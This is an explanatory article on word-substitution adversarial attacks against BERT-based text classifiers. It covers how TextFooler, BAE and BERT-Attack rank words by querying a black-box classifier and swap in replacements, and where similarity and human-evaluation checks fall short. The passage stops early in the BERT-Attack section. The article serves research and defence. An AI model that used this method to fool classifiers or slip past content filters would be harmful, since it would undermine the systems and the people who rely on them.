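# Attacks on text classifiers that use a language model to choose replacement words, and how people judge the results

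## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and masked language models

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news story. An attack on a classifier changes a few words so that the program assigns the wrong label, although a person would still pick the right one. Three attacks from 2020, BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE, take the new words from a masked language model, a neural network that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. These words tend to fit the sentence but may change its meaning, and whether people accept the result depends a good deal on which question they are asked about it.

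Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, describe a new attack that evolves altered texts over many rounds. *RTD-Guard* (2026) proposes a way to detect tampering and tests it on attacks including BAE and TextFooler, a 2019 attack. It concentrates on word replacement because spell-checkers catch many attacks that rely on typing errors, and attacks that rewrite whole sentences succeed less often and change the meaning more.

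### What a classifier returns

Most of the classifiers under attack in this literature are versions of BERT, a language network that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT reads a text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, turn the network into a classifier by adding one layer. A special token at the front of the text has its own vector, C, which stands for the text as a whole. The new layer multiplies C by a matrix W that has one row for each label, and passes the resulting scores through a function called softmax:

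$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, and researchers usually call that probability the classifier's confidence.

An adversarial example starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced TextFooler, write F for the classifier and X for the original text. They require two things of the altered text:

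$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Sim measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest value the attacker will accept. Anyone can check the condition on the left by running the classifier again. Sim is the difficult part, because it has to stand in for a person's judgement that the text is still the same in the ways that matter.

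Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) give a typical example in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. A reviewer complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and a classifier labels the review negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaces "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labels the review positive with 59.8% confidence, though few readers would agree.

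The idea of adversarial examples came from image recognition, where an attacker can change very many pixel values by a tiny amount and leave a picture that looks the same to a person. Words cannot be changed this way, because there is nothing halfway between "kids" and "youngsters". In text, as Alzantot and colleagues put it, "all changes are perceptible". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that someone has to state which visible changes count as harmless. They define a successful adversarial example as one that fools the model and also meets explicit constraints, which may concern its meaning, its grammar, the number of characters that differ, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) makes the same point, that an evaluation has to consider meaning and fluency as well as whether the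 label changed.

### Searching with nothing but scores

Most word-level attacks assume a black-box setting, in which the attacker does not know the classifier's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and see the predicted label and its confidence score. An attacker who had the parameters could use the network's gradients to compute which words matter, but a black-box attacker has to find out by querying the classifier repeatedly. This setting still gives the attacker more information than a service that returned only labels, because the confidence score shows whether a change helped even when the label stays the same.

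The usual attack first ranks the words of the text by how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label depends on each. It then takes the top-ranked word and draws up a candidate set of possible replacements. Automatic filters remove candidates that seem to break the grammar or change the meaning. The attack puts each remaining candidate into the text and queries the classifier. If a candidate flips the label, the search ends. Otherwise, the attack keeps the candidate that most lowers confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

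Alzantot and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines the better ones and mutates the offspring. Morris and colleagues compared it with the word-by-word search on short film reviews, under TextFooler's constraints. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of texts and the word-by-word search on 91.1%, but the genetic algorithm needed about 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for the word-by-word search. The higher success rate is not worth the extra queries for an attacker who pays for them or fears that thousands of near-identical texts will attract attention.

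### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler is the most straightforward example of rank-and-replace, and later papers use it as a baseline. Morris and colleagues ran it on a one-sentence review that a BERT classifier had rated positive with 99.1% confidence: "[broomfield] uncovers a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue".

TextFooler begins by deleting each word in turn and querying the classifier on what remains. If Y is the correct label and F<sub>Y</sub> the confidence in it, the importance of word w<sub>i</sub> is the fall that its deletion causes:

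$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

In an invented example, deleting "powerful" lowers the confidence in the positive label from 0.99 to 0.70, and deleting "screen" lowers it to 0.98. Their scores are 0.29 and 0.01. If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's confidence, so a word whose deletion left 0.40 positive and 0.60 negative would score 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18. TextFooler then removes common function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

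Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

**Candidates.** The replacement words come from counter-fitted word vectors. Ordinary word vectors come from the company that words keep: if two words turn up in similar surroundings in a large body of text, their vectors end up close together. Opposites turn up in similar surroundings as well. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the closest neighbour of "east" is "west", and the neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, correct this afterwards. They take 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms from existing lexical databases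 and shift the vectors so as to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d) \;+\; \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d \;+\; \sum_{\text{old neighbours}} \max(0,\, d - d_0)$$

Here d is the distance between two vectors after the shift (one minus the cosine of the angle between them), and d<sub>0</sub> is their distance before it. The antonym sum pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, and the synonym sum pulls synonyms together. The remaining sum penalizes separating words that used to be close, which roughly preserves the rest of the space.

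Counter-fitting raised the correlation between GloVe and a human ranking of word pairs by similarity of meaning from 0.41 to 0.58. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". But "overpriced" implies a criticism, "afford" is a verb, and the new neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC". More important for an attack, each word has only one vector, whatever sentence it appears in.

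TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original word exceeds a threshold. Jin and colleagues give the threshold as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues, who examined the attack, give 0.5, which would admit many looser matches.

**Filters.** A part-of-speech tagger removes candidates that are not, say, adjectives when the original is one. The remaining filter looks at the whole sentence. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, turns a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. Sentence-encoder similarity is the cosine between the vector **u** of the original and the vector **v** of the changed text:

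$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Cer and colleagues prefer a version based on the angle, 1 − arccos(cos)/π, which turns a cosine of 0.90 into 0.86, so thresholds from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same version. TextFooler uses the plain cosine and rejects any candidate that falls below its threshold. In the paper's prose, the encoder compares the candidate with the source text, but in its pseudocode, the comparison is with the current text, which may already have been altered. If the pseudocode is correct, small changes in meaning could add up over several swaps.

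On a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity, the more accurate version of the encoder reached a correlation of 0.782 with their scores. That is respectable for ordinary pairs of sentences, but an attack produces pairs that share nearly all their words. Across their classification experiments, Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words explained almost all the variation in average similarity (an r-squared of 0.94). They took this as a sign that both measures are useful. It may also mean that the encoder's score depends mostly on how many words have changed, and much less on which ones.

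The filter does remove some nonsense. Without it, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive". With it, TextFooler used "affective" instead, but also changed "faces" to "face" and left the verb plural.

If several surviving candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. In the Broomfield review, it replaced "powerful" with "pompous" and "intrigue" with "plots", and the classifier's answer changed to negative with 59.2% confidence. This is a success by the formal definition, but calling a story "pompous enough" to do anything is hardly praise, and a person who read only the altered line might well agree with the classifier. In another review from the same run, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the classifier's answer went from negative with 83.9%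 confidence to positive with 99.8%, which is a defensible reading of the altered text.

Some of TextFooler's outputs are odd. Jin and colleagues report that it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to "show" in the sense of giving evidence. The vector for "show" covers both that sense and the one in the sentence, and the lookup that produced "testify" did not use the surrounding words. Similarly, "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Raters who later saw TextFooler's changes beside the originals were, on average, unsure whether the meaning was preserved.

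As an attack on the classifiers of 2019 it was nonetheless very effective:

| Texts | BERT's accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |

After-attack accuracy counts every text, including those the victim classifier got wrong before the attack. The attack success rate counts only the texts the attacker attempted, which are the ones the victim had labelled correctly. For the one-sentence reviews, the success rate is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6%, which matches the figure Morris and colleagues give.

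### What a masked language model learns

An obvious way to avoid substitutions like "testify the ransom money" is to choose candidates that fit the sentence. Alzantot and colleagues already did something similar by taking a word's eight nearest neighbours and keeping the four that a language model rated most probable in that position. The attacks of 2020 use a masked language model to generate candidates and drop the neighbour list, or at least no longer start from it.

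Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, some 3.3 billion words together. In each passage the training program picks 15% of the token positions at random. At most of these it replaces the token with a mask symbol, so that "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is" followed by a blank, and the network has to predict the missing token. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

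$$\mathcal{L}_{MLM} = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i \in m} -\log p(x_i \mid x^{masked})\Big)$$

where m is the set of hidden positions, x<sub>i</sub> the token that really stood at position i, and x<sup>masked</sup> the passage with the blanks in it. The expectation is an average over passages and over random choices of what to hide. If the network gives "hairy" a probability of 0.05, the loss for that blank is −log 0.05, about 3.0 with natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero.

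The probabilities themselves come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary:

$$p(x_t \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(e(x_t)^{T} h_t\big)}{\sum_{x'} \exp\big(e(x')^{T} h_t\big)}$$

The vector h<sub>t</sub> represents what the visible words imply about position t, and e(x′) is the vector of a candidate token x′. Every token in the vocabulary receives some probability, and tokens whose vectors better match h<sub>t</sub> receive more.

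A network minimises this loss when its probabilities match how often each token fills such a gap in the training text. The distribution after "my dog is" therefore estimates what people write there, which is sometimes "hairy" and probably more often "sick" or "gone". It does not estimate which words could replace "hairy" without changing what the statement means. The word "hairy" is hidden from the network, and the loss depends only on the probability assigned to that exact token. A synonym therefore earns no partial credit and an opposite incurs no extra penalty, even though opposites such as "good" and "bad" fill many of the same gaps.

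Clark and colleagues mention a masked language model that recovers the hidden token 65% of the time. An attacker wants the other words that the model ranks highly, because a correct guess would just restore the original text.

At 10% of the positions chosen for prediction, BERT's training program inserts a random token ("my dog is apple"), and at another 10% it leaves the original token unchanged. BERT has to predict the original token at these positions too, so it also learns to produce a distribution for a position where a word is visible. This matters for attacks that leave the original word in place while using BERT to find alternatives. Devlin and colleagues say that they keep some words unchanged to bias the network's representation towards the word actually there.

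### Perplexity

The negative log-probability that trains a language model can also score a finished text. Perplexity is the exponential of its average over all the words. It normally comes from a model that reads from left to right and assigns each word a probability given the words before it. For a text of n words,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

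If a model gives the four words of "The film was dull" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.02, their product is 0.0001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0001, which is 10. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words at every step. Researchers interpret lower perplexity as greater fluency.

An attack might replace the last word, "dull", with "blunt", which is a synonym when describing knives. If the model gives "blunt" a probability of 0.0002, the perplexity rises to 31.6, which correctly indicates a problem. If the replacement is "great" and the model gives it a probability of 0.04, the perplexity falls to 8.4. The lower perplexity counts as an improvement even though the new word reverses the review's meaning.

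Perplexity is also less sensitive to a single substitution in a longer text. If the later words keep their probabilities, replacing a word with one a hundred times less probable more than triples the perplexity of a four-word sentence, but raises that of a 215-word review, the average length for IMDB, by only about 2%. A substitution that would be obvious to anyone who reads that far can therefore have little effect on the perplexity of a long review.

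### Four questions for a human judge

Researchers therefore also ask people to judge the results, but they have asked quite different questions. The failures in the table are examples from Morris and colleagues, and most are variations on the opening line of a Shakespeare sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Question | What the judge usually reads | A change that fails |
|---|---|---|
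| Is it grammatical? | The changed text, alone or beside the original | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| What is its label? | The changed text alone | "Why" becomes "wherefore", where the task is to tell modern from early modern English |
| Does it keep the meaning? | Both texts, side by side | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Does it look altered? | Changed and untouched texts, mixed together | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

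Label preservation, which some papers call validity, means that people give the changed text the same class as the original. For meaning preservation, a judge has to see both texts and agree that they say the same thing. Suspicion is the share of texts that readers believe a computer has altered.

Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. Far more often, a replacement changes the meaning but not the label. A review that complains of terrible lighting instead of terrible acting makes a different complaint, but it is still negative. Whether the label changes also depends on the task. Changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" would not affect the sentiment of a film review. Jin and colleagues point out that the same change spoils an example in textual entailment, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, because "a kid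 with red hat is running" does not imply that the kid is a girl.

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers two of these questions. The volunteers gave the changed reviews their original label in 92.3% of their answers. They rated the similarity of the two versions 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call the perceived difference small, but 2.23 is only slightly on the similar side of the midpoint, 2.5. The label result alone would have made the changes look nearly harmless.

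The wording of a question also affects how people answer it. Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They instead asked raters how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." For grammar, they recommend showing raters both texts and asking whether the changes introduced errors, since many genuine film reviews are already ungrammatical. To measure suspicion, they asked, "Is this text real or computer-altered?"

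The requirements an altered text must meet depend on how the attacker plans to use it. Morris and colleagues note that the same sentence can go unnoticed in a kindergartner's homework but stand out in an academic paper. A plagiarist trying to get past a checker has to keep the paper grammatical. Someone distributing an illegal copy of a document has to preserve its meaning but can ignore suspicion, because the readers know the file has been altered and want it anyway.

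## BAE: masking a word and letting BERT fill the gap

BAE, short for BERT-based adversarial examples, keeps most of TextFooler's procedure, including its assumption of black-box access, but gets replacement words from a masked language model. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor". A lookup among the neighbours of "poor" may return "broke", because "poor" can also mean short of money, while a model that reads the whole sentence is more likely to return "terrible".

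### The procedure

The basic mode, BAE-R, only replaces words:

1. Rank the words by importance, much as TextFooler does, by deleting each in turn.
2. Mask the top-ranked word and give the sentence to an ordinary pre-trained BERT. Keep the 50 most probable words for the gap.
3. Discard function words such as "the", and any word whose part of speech differs from the original's. For sentiment tasks, also discard antonyms of the original word, using counter-fitted vectors to find them.
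4. Discard candidates that bring the sentence-encoder similarity below 0.8.
5. Choose among the remaining candidates as TextFooler does: take the most similar one that changes the label or, failing that, the one that most lowers confidence in the correct label, and go on to the next word.

The attack succeeds as soon as the label changes and fails if BAE runs out of words to try. Each new mask goes into the current version of the text, so BERT's later predictions depend on the earlier replacements.

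The similarity filter in step 4 is weaker than it seems. One of BAE's authors described the original code in emails quoted in TextAttack, a software library that re-implements published attacks. The code used USE to compare only a 15-word window around each change. For texts shorter than 15 words, the threshold dropped from 0.8 to 0.1, which accepts almost anything. As in TextFooler's pseudocode, the comparison was with the text just before each change, not with the original.

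In four of the seven datasets that Garg and Ramakrishnan used, the average text has fewer than 12 words, so the filter was practically off for many of the texts. This probably explains why the product reviews that BAE-R altered had an average similarity of only 0.772, even though each change was supposed to score at least 0.8. For longer texts, the filter was stricter than the stated threshold. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the TextFooler code that BAE's is based on leaves out a division by π when it computes similarity. TextAttack sets its own threshold at 0.936 to compensate.

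BAE's other modes insert words as well. To insert one, BAE places a mask to the left or right of an existing word and lets BERT fill it. There is no part-of-speech check in this case, because an inserted word has no original to match. Garg and Ramakrishnan show what each mode did to a positive review, "This film offers many delights and surprises":

| Attack | Operation at each position | Altered review |
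|---|---|---|
| BAE-R | Replace the word | "This movie offers enough delights and surprises" |
| BAE-I | Insert a word beside it | "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" |
| BAE-R/I | Replace the word or insert one | "This lovely film serves several pleasure and surprises" |
| BAE-R+I | Replace the word, then insert one | "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises" |
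| TextFooler | Replace the word with a neighbour | "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises" |

A BERT classifier labelled all five versions negative. It is plainly wrong about the BAE-R+I version, which praises the film more warmly than the original review did. TextFooler's version is hard to read as a sentence.

### Why the candidates fit the sentence

BERT ranks words by how probable they are in the gap, given the rest of the text. In "The waiters ___ our plates before we had finished", the gap needs a verb, the plural subject rules out "clears", and people write "cleared our plates" far more often than "evacuated our plates". Words that break agreement, are the wrong part of speech or make an odd phrase seldom filled such gaps in BERT's training text, so BERT gives them low probabilities. TextFooler's neighbour list has no information about how well a word fits the surrounding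 text, so TextFooler has to rely on filters to remove words that do not fit.

*What BERT is not* (2019) shows that one extra letter of context can change all of BERT's top predictions. After "A hammer is a", they are "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device". After "A hammer is an", they are "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive", which all begin with a vowel.

Adding "not" affects BERT's predictions much less than the article does, although the negation decides whether the sentence is true. For "A robin is a", the first two predictions are "bird" and "robin", and for "A robin is not a", they are "robin" and "bird".

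BAE's output is less fluent than BERT's first choices would be, because the attack picks the candidate that most affects the victim model, even if BERT ranks it fortieth. TextAttack's version also sets no minimum probability. This may explain the phrase "serves several pleasure" in the table.

### Why the candidates need not keep the meaning

Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". Once BAE has masked the last word, "the food was good" and "the food was bad" are the same text, so BERT returns the same 50 candidates with the same probabilities for both. No word on that list can mean both "good" and "bad", so at least half of the list is wrong for at least one of the two reviews.

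The following table uses invented probabilities and filter results to illustrate what might happen to a few candidates.

| Candidate for "the food was ___" | Probability | Part-of-speech filter | USE filter for a short text | Antonym filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.09 | passes | passes | passes |
| bad | 0.06 | passes | passes | fails |
| served | 0.04 | fails | | |
| cold | 0.03 | passes | passes | passes |
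| free | 0.02 | passes | passes | passes |

"Bad" is an adjective, like "good", so the part-of-speech filter accepts it. The review has only four words, so the USE filter accepts nearly everything. Only the antonym filter can reject "bad", and BAE applies that filter only to sentiment tasks. TextAttack's version has no antonym filter, so running BAE from that library on restaurant reviews could well produce "the food was bad". "Cold" is not an antonym of "good" and passes all the filters, but it also turns the review into a complaint.

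If the victim then labels "the food was bad" negative, BAE counts this as a success, even though the classifier is right. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) argues that the model that checks similarity is the one in error in such cases. In his example, an entailment classifier had to decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side. His antonym attack changed the statement to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switched from entailment to contradiction. USE still gave the two statements a similarity of 0.93.

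A longer text can make BERT less likely to suggest "bad". After "We asked for a second helping because the food was", it should strongly favour positive words. But BAE starts with the words whose deletion most lowers the victim classifier's confidence, and the rest of the text tends not to repeat what those words convey. BAE therefore probably masks the words that the context gives BERT the least information about.

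Several studies measured how often BERT's suggestions are synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took the words that TextFooler had changed in news stories, masked them, and looked up BERT's 30 most probable candidates in WordNet, a lexical database. (They describe BAE as leaving the word visible, but BAE's pseudocode masks it, as does the code in TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*.) The average list of 30 contained:

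| Relation to the original word | Masked BERT | Counter-fitted neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0.06 | 0 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.57 | 1.55 |
| None of these | 28.93 | 27.22 |

At this rate, BERT supplies one synonym with the right sense for every 12 or 13 words that an attacker masks, and nearly as many antonyms. The lists that TextFooler searches are only slightly better.

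These counts somewhat underrate both methods, because WordNet's synonym sets are narrow. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) note in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* that WordNet does not list "great" as a synonym of "good". Some of the 28.93 remaining words would therefore be acceptable to a reader. Chiang and Lee judge most of them unrelated to the original word, but they did not ask human raters.

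BERT has trouble separating synonyms from antonyms even when a prompt names the relation. *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (2019) compared BERT's answers to prompts for a word's synonyms with its answers to prompts for the same word's antonyms. The two sets overlapped by 58% to 70%, depending on the size of the model and the number of answers, when they should have had nothing in common.

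### Whether the similarity filter can make up for this

BAE relies on USE to reject fluent words that change the meaning. Chiang and Lee tested USE on this task by replacing between one and ten words per news story, using the 15-word window. Similarity scores after antonym swaps stayed close to those after synonym swaps. Even when they substituted random common words, the scores remained roughly above 0.80. They conclude that USE assigns similar vectors to sentences that differ in only a few words, whether or not the meaning has changed.

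The usual benchmarks for sentence encoders would not reveal this weakness. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues report that the sentence pairs in one standard benchmark average 55.8 on a 100-point measure of shared words. They built a test set, HEROS, whose pairs differ by about one word and average 92.9. When they ran 60 encoders on it, the results depended mainly on the training data. Encoders trained on paraphrase data generally gave low similarity scores to antonym swaps and negations, while those trained only on questions and answers gave high scores to negated sentences. An attacker could therefore build a filter that catches replacements like "bad", at least for some kinds of change, but would have to choose the encoder for that purpose.

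Morris is more favourable to USE. He ran one attack that used WordNet synonyms to fool classifiers and another that used antonyms to fool the similarity model. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often. He takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real classifier errors. The result is less reassuring for BAE, because hardly any of the replacement words BAE chooses from are synonyms.

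An alternative is to use the original word when ranking the candidates, instead of bringing it in only afterwards through filters. Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022), in *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, study lexical substitution, the task of finding words that could replace a given word in its sentence. They write C for the context, T for the original word and s for a substitute, and combine two probabilities:

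$$P(s \mid C, T) \propto \frac{P(s \mid C)\,P(s \mid T)}{P(s)}$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if C and T are independent once s is known. P(s | C) measures how well the substitute fits the gap, and BAE's ranking uses only this term. P(s | T) measures how close the substitute is to the original word. Dividing by P(s) avoids counting a word's general frequency twice.

Arefyev and colleagues tried several versions of this idea, including some that penalise common words less. One of their models, context2vec, predicts a word from its surroundings without seeing it. Its first suggestion matched a human annotator's substitute 7.8% of the time, and 28.0% of the time once they added information about the original word. An attacker can also give BERT this information by leaving the word visible, as BERT-Attack does. According to *LexSubCon* (2021), partially hiding the word worked better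 in earlier lexical substitution experiments than masking it completely or leaving it visible.

### Results against classifiers

The table gives BERT's accuracy on four sentiment datasets after each attack, with the average USE similarity in brackets. MR is a collection of one-sentence film reviews.

| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
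| Amazon | 96.0% | 30.0% (0.787) | 36.0% (0.772) | 20.0% (0.922) | 11.0% (0.899) | 14.0% (0.830) |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% (0.833) | 31.0% (0.856) | 25.0% (0.936) | 16.0% (0.916) | 12.0% (0.871) |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% (0.877) | 46.0% (0.835) | 31.0% (0.929) | 22.0% (0.909) | 16.0% (0.856) |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% (0.902) | 44.1% (0.871) | 32.1% (0.958) | 20.3% (0.941) | 19.2% (0.917) |

The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB test sets contain only 100 texts each, so the gap between BAE-R and TextFooler on Amazon is six reviews. The IMDB texts average 18 words, far fewer than the full-length reviews in TextFooler's original tests. The TextFooler baseline also seems to depend on the settings. It left BERT with 30.7% accuracy on one-sentence film reviews in the BAE tests, compared with 11.5% in the tests by Jin and colleagues.

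TextFooler was stronger than BAE-R against BERT on six of the seven datasets, though Garg and Ramakrishnan say only that it is "sometimes" stronger. They suggest that TextFooler does better because the attacking BERT and the victim BERT began as the same pre-trained network. If the attacker's BERT ranks two words as good candidates for the same gap, the victim may represent them similarly, and swapping them may not change its prediction much. They did not test this explanation, for example by taking candidates from an unrelated model.

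The BAE paper's other results fit a similar explanation. BAE-R beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons on two older kinds of classifier, a recurrent and a convolutional network. Both networks read words as counter-fitted vectors, and TextFooler searches such vectors for close neighbours, so its replacements may have changed the networks' input very little. If so, an attack is at a disadvantage when it takes its candidates from the representation that the classifier uses, and BAE-R's results are weaker evidence that masked language models are generally stronger.

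BAE-R beat TextFooler against BERT on TREC, where a classifier sorts questions into six types. It reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 37.2%, compared with 42.8% for TextFooler. But in a question that begins "What city", BERT might well suggest "year" in place of "city", which would change the question's correct type as well as the classifier's prediction. TREC questions average fewer than eight words, so the similarity filter would rarely reject a replacement, and the antonym filter is only for sentiment tasks. Garg and Ramakrishnan did not report human judgements for TREC, so it is unclear how many of the successful attacks left the correct type unchanged.

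The TREC attacks also changed a large share of each text. The classifiers stayed fairly accurate when BAE could change no more than 20% of the words, and the attacks reached their full effect at 40% to 50%, which is three or four words in such short questions.

Insertion contributed more to the attack than replacement did. On the one-sentence film reviews, BAE-R/I fooled BERT on 24.3% of test texts where replacement alone failed, and on 12.9% where insertion alone failed. Insertion can change a text's meaning even though it keeps every original word. The function-word filter blocks "not", but putting "supposedly" before "good" still undermines the praise.

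Researchers still use BAE as a baseline. Singh and colleagues compared it with their 2026 evolutionary attack. In the reported case most favourable to the new attack, BAE reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 27.6%. The new attack reduced it to 5.8% but changed nearly twice as many words.

### The human study

Garg and Ramakrishnan took 100 unmodified texts from each of three datasets and mixed them with the successful outputs of BAE-R, BAE-R+I and TextFooler against BERT. Three annotators first read 50 other unmodified texts to learn what the data looked like. They then labelled the sentiment of every text in the mix and rated its naturalness from 1 (certainly adversarial) to 5 (certainly original), considering its grammar and how likely it was to come from the original data.

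| Texts | Sentiment accuracy, first dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset | Naturalness, first dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 95.7% | 90.3% | 93.3% | 4.26 |
| TextFooler | 79.1% | 83.1% | 82.0% | 3.17 |
| BAE-R | 85.2% | 84.3% | 84.6% | 3.91 |
| BAE-R+I | 83.8% | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3.71 |

On the naturalness scale, 3 is neutral and 4 means "likely an original sample". BAE-R came close to 4 on the first dataset, while TextFooler was only slightly above neutral. This is good evidence that masked prediction produces less noticeable changes. BAE-R's advantage in sentiment accuracy is smaller, at barely more than one percentage point on the second dataset.

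All three attacks made the sentiment harder for people to recognise. On the first dataset, annotators correctly labelled 95.7% of the original texts but only 85.2% of the texts altered by BAE-R. Some of the attack's successes are therefore texts whose sentiment had changed or become unclear to people, yet they still count as classifier errors in the after-attack accuracy.

The annotators never compared an altered text with its original, so their answers measure label preservation and a mixture of grammar and suspicion that the text had been altered, but not meaning preservation. The human study therefore gives little direct support to the paper's claim of better "semantic coherence", and later studies in which people judged meaning had less favourable results for BAE.

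The USE scores conflict with the annotators' judgments even on the questions the annotators did answer. BAE-R+I had a higher average similarity than BAE-R for all 21 combinations of classifier and dataset, but annotators found the sentiment of its texts harder to recognise on all three datasets and rated them less natural. Garg and Ramakrishnan first take the higher similarity as evidence that insertion makes up for some of the damage that replacement does, but after the human study they say that it exposes the shortcomings of USE. The second interpretation is more convincing, because the annotators read the texts.

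The mismatch probably arises because USE depends heavily on how many original words remain. An extra word gives the attack another way to change the label, so it can stop sooner and leave more of the text unchanged. BAE-I, which keeps every original word in order, had the highest similarity of any mode. But a strange addition, such as "platform" in "lovely film platform", still sounds wrong to a reader even when the original words remain.

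The same problem affects the comparison with TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan write that all the BAE modes have higher average similarity than TextFooler, but in their own figures for BERT, BAE-R had the lowest similarity of any attack, including TextFooler, on Amazon, IMDB and MR. BAE-R also had the highest sentiment accuracy of the attacks in the human study on every dataset.

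## BERT-Attack: replacing a word that the model can still see

BAE hides a word before BERT predicts what could fill the gap, so its candidates depend only on the rest of the sentence. BERT-Attack, which appeared the same year, leaves the word in place and takes the other words that BERT predicts for that position. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe this in *BERT-ATTACK* as turning BERT against itself, because an ordinary pre-trained BERT supplies the words and the main targets are BERT models trained further as classifiers. They expect the visible word to keep the replacements closer to the original meaning. It does bring in more related words, but related words can still change the meaning, as when "cat" replaces "dog" or "good" replaces "bad", and their human study did not directly test whether the meaning was preserved.

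### From ranking to replacement

BERT-Attack ranks the words of a text by masking each one in turn, where TextFooler and BAE delete it. If o<sub>y</sub>(S) is the victim's logit for the correct label y on the text S, the importance of word w<sub>i</sub> is

$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\backslash w_i})$$

A logit is the score that a classifier computes for a label before the softmax step. Ranking words by logits differs slightly from ranking them by probability. If masking a word lowers the logits of both labels by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but the formula still gives the word an importance of 1. An attacker can't see the logits if a service returns only probabilities. OpenAttack, a software library similar to TextAttack, ranks words by probability instead.

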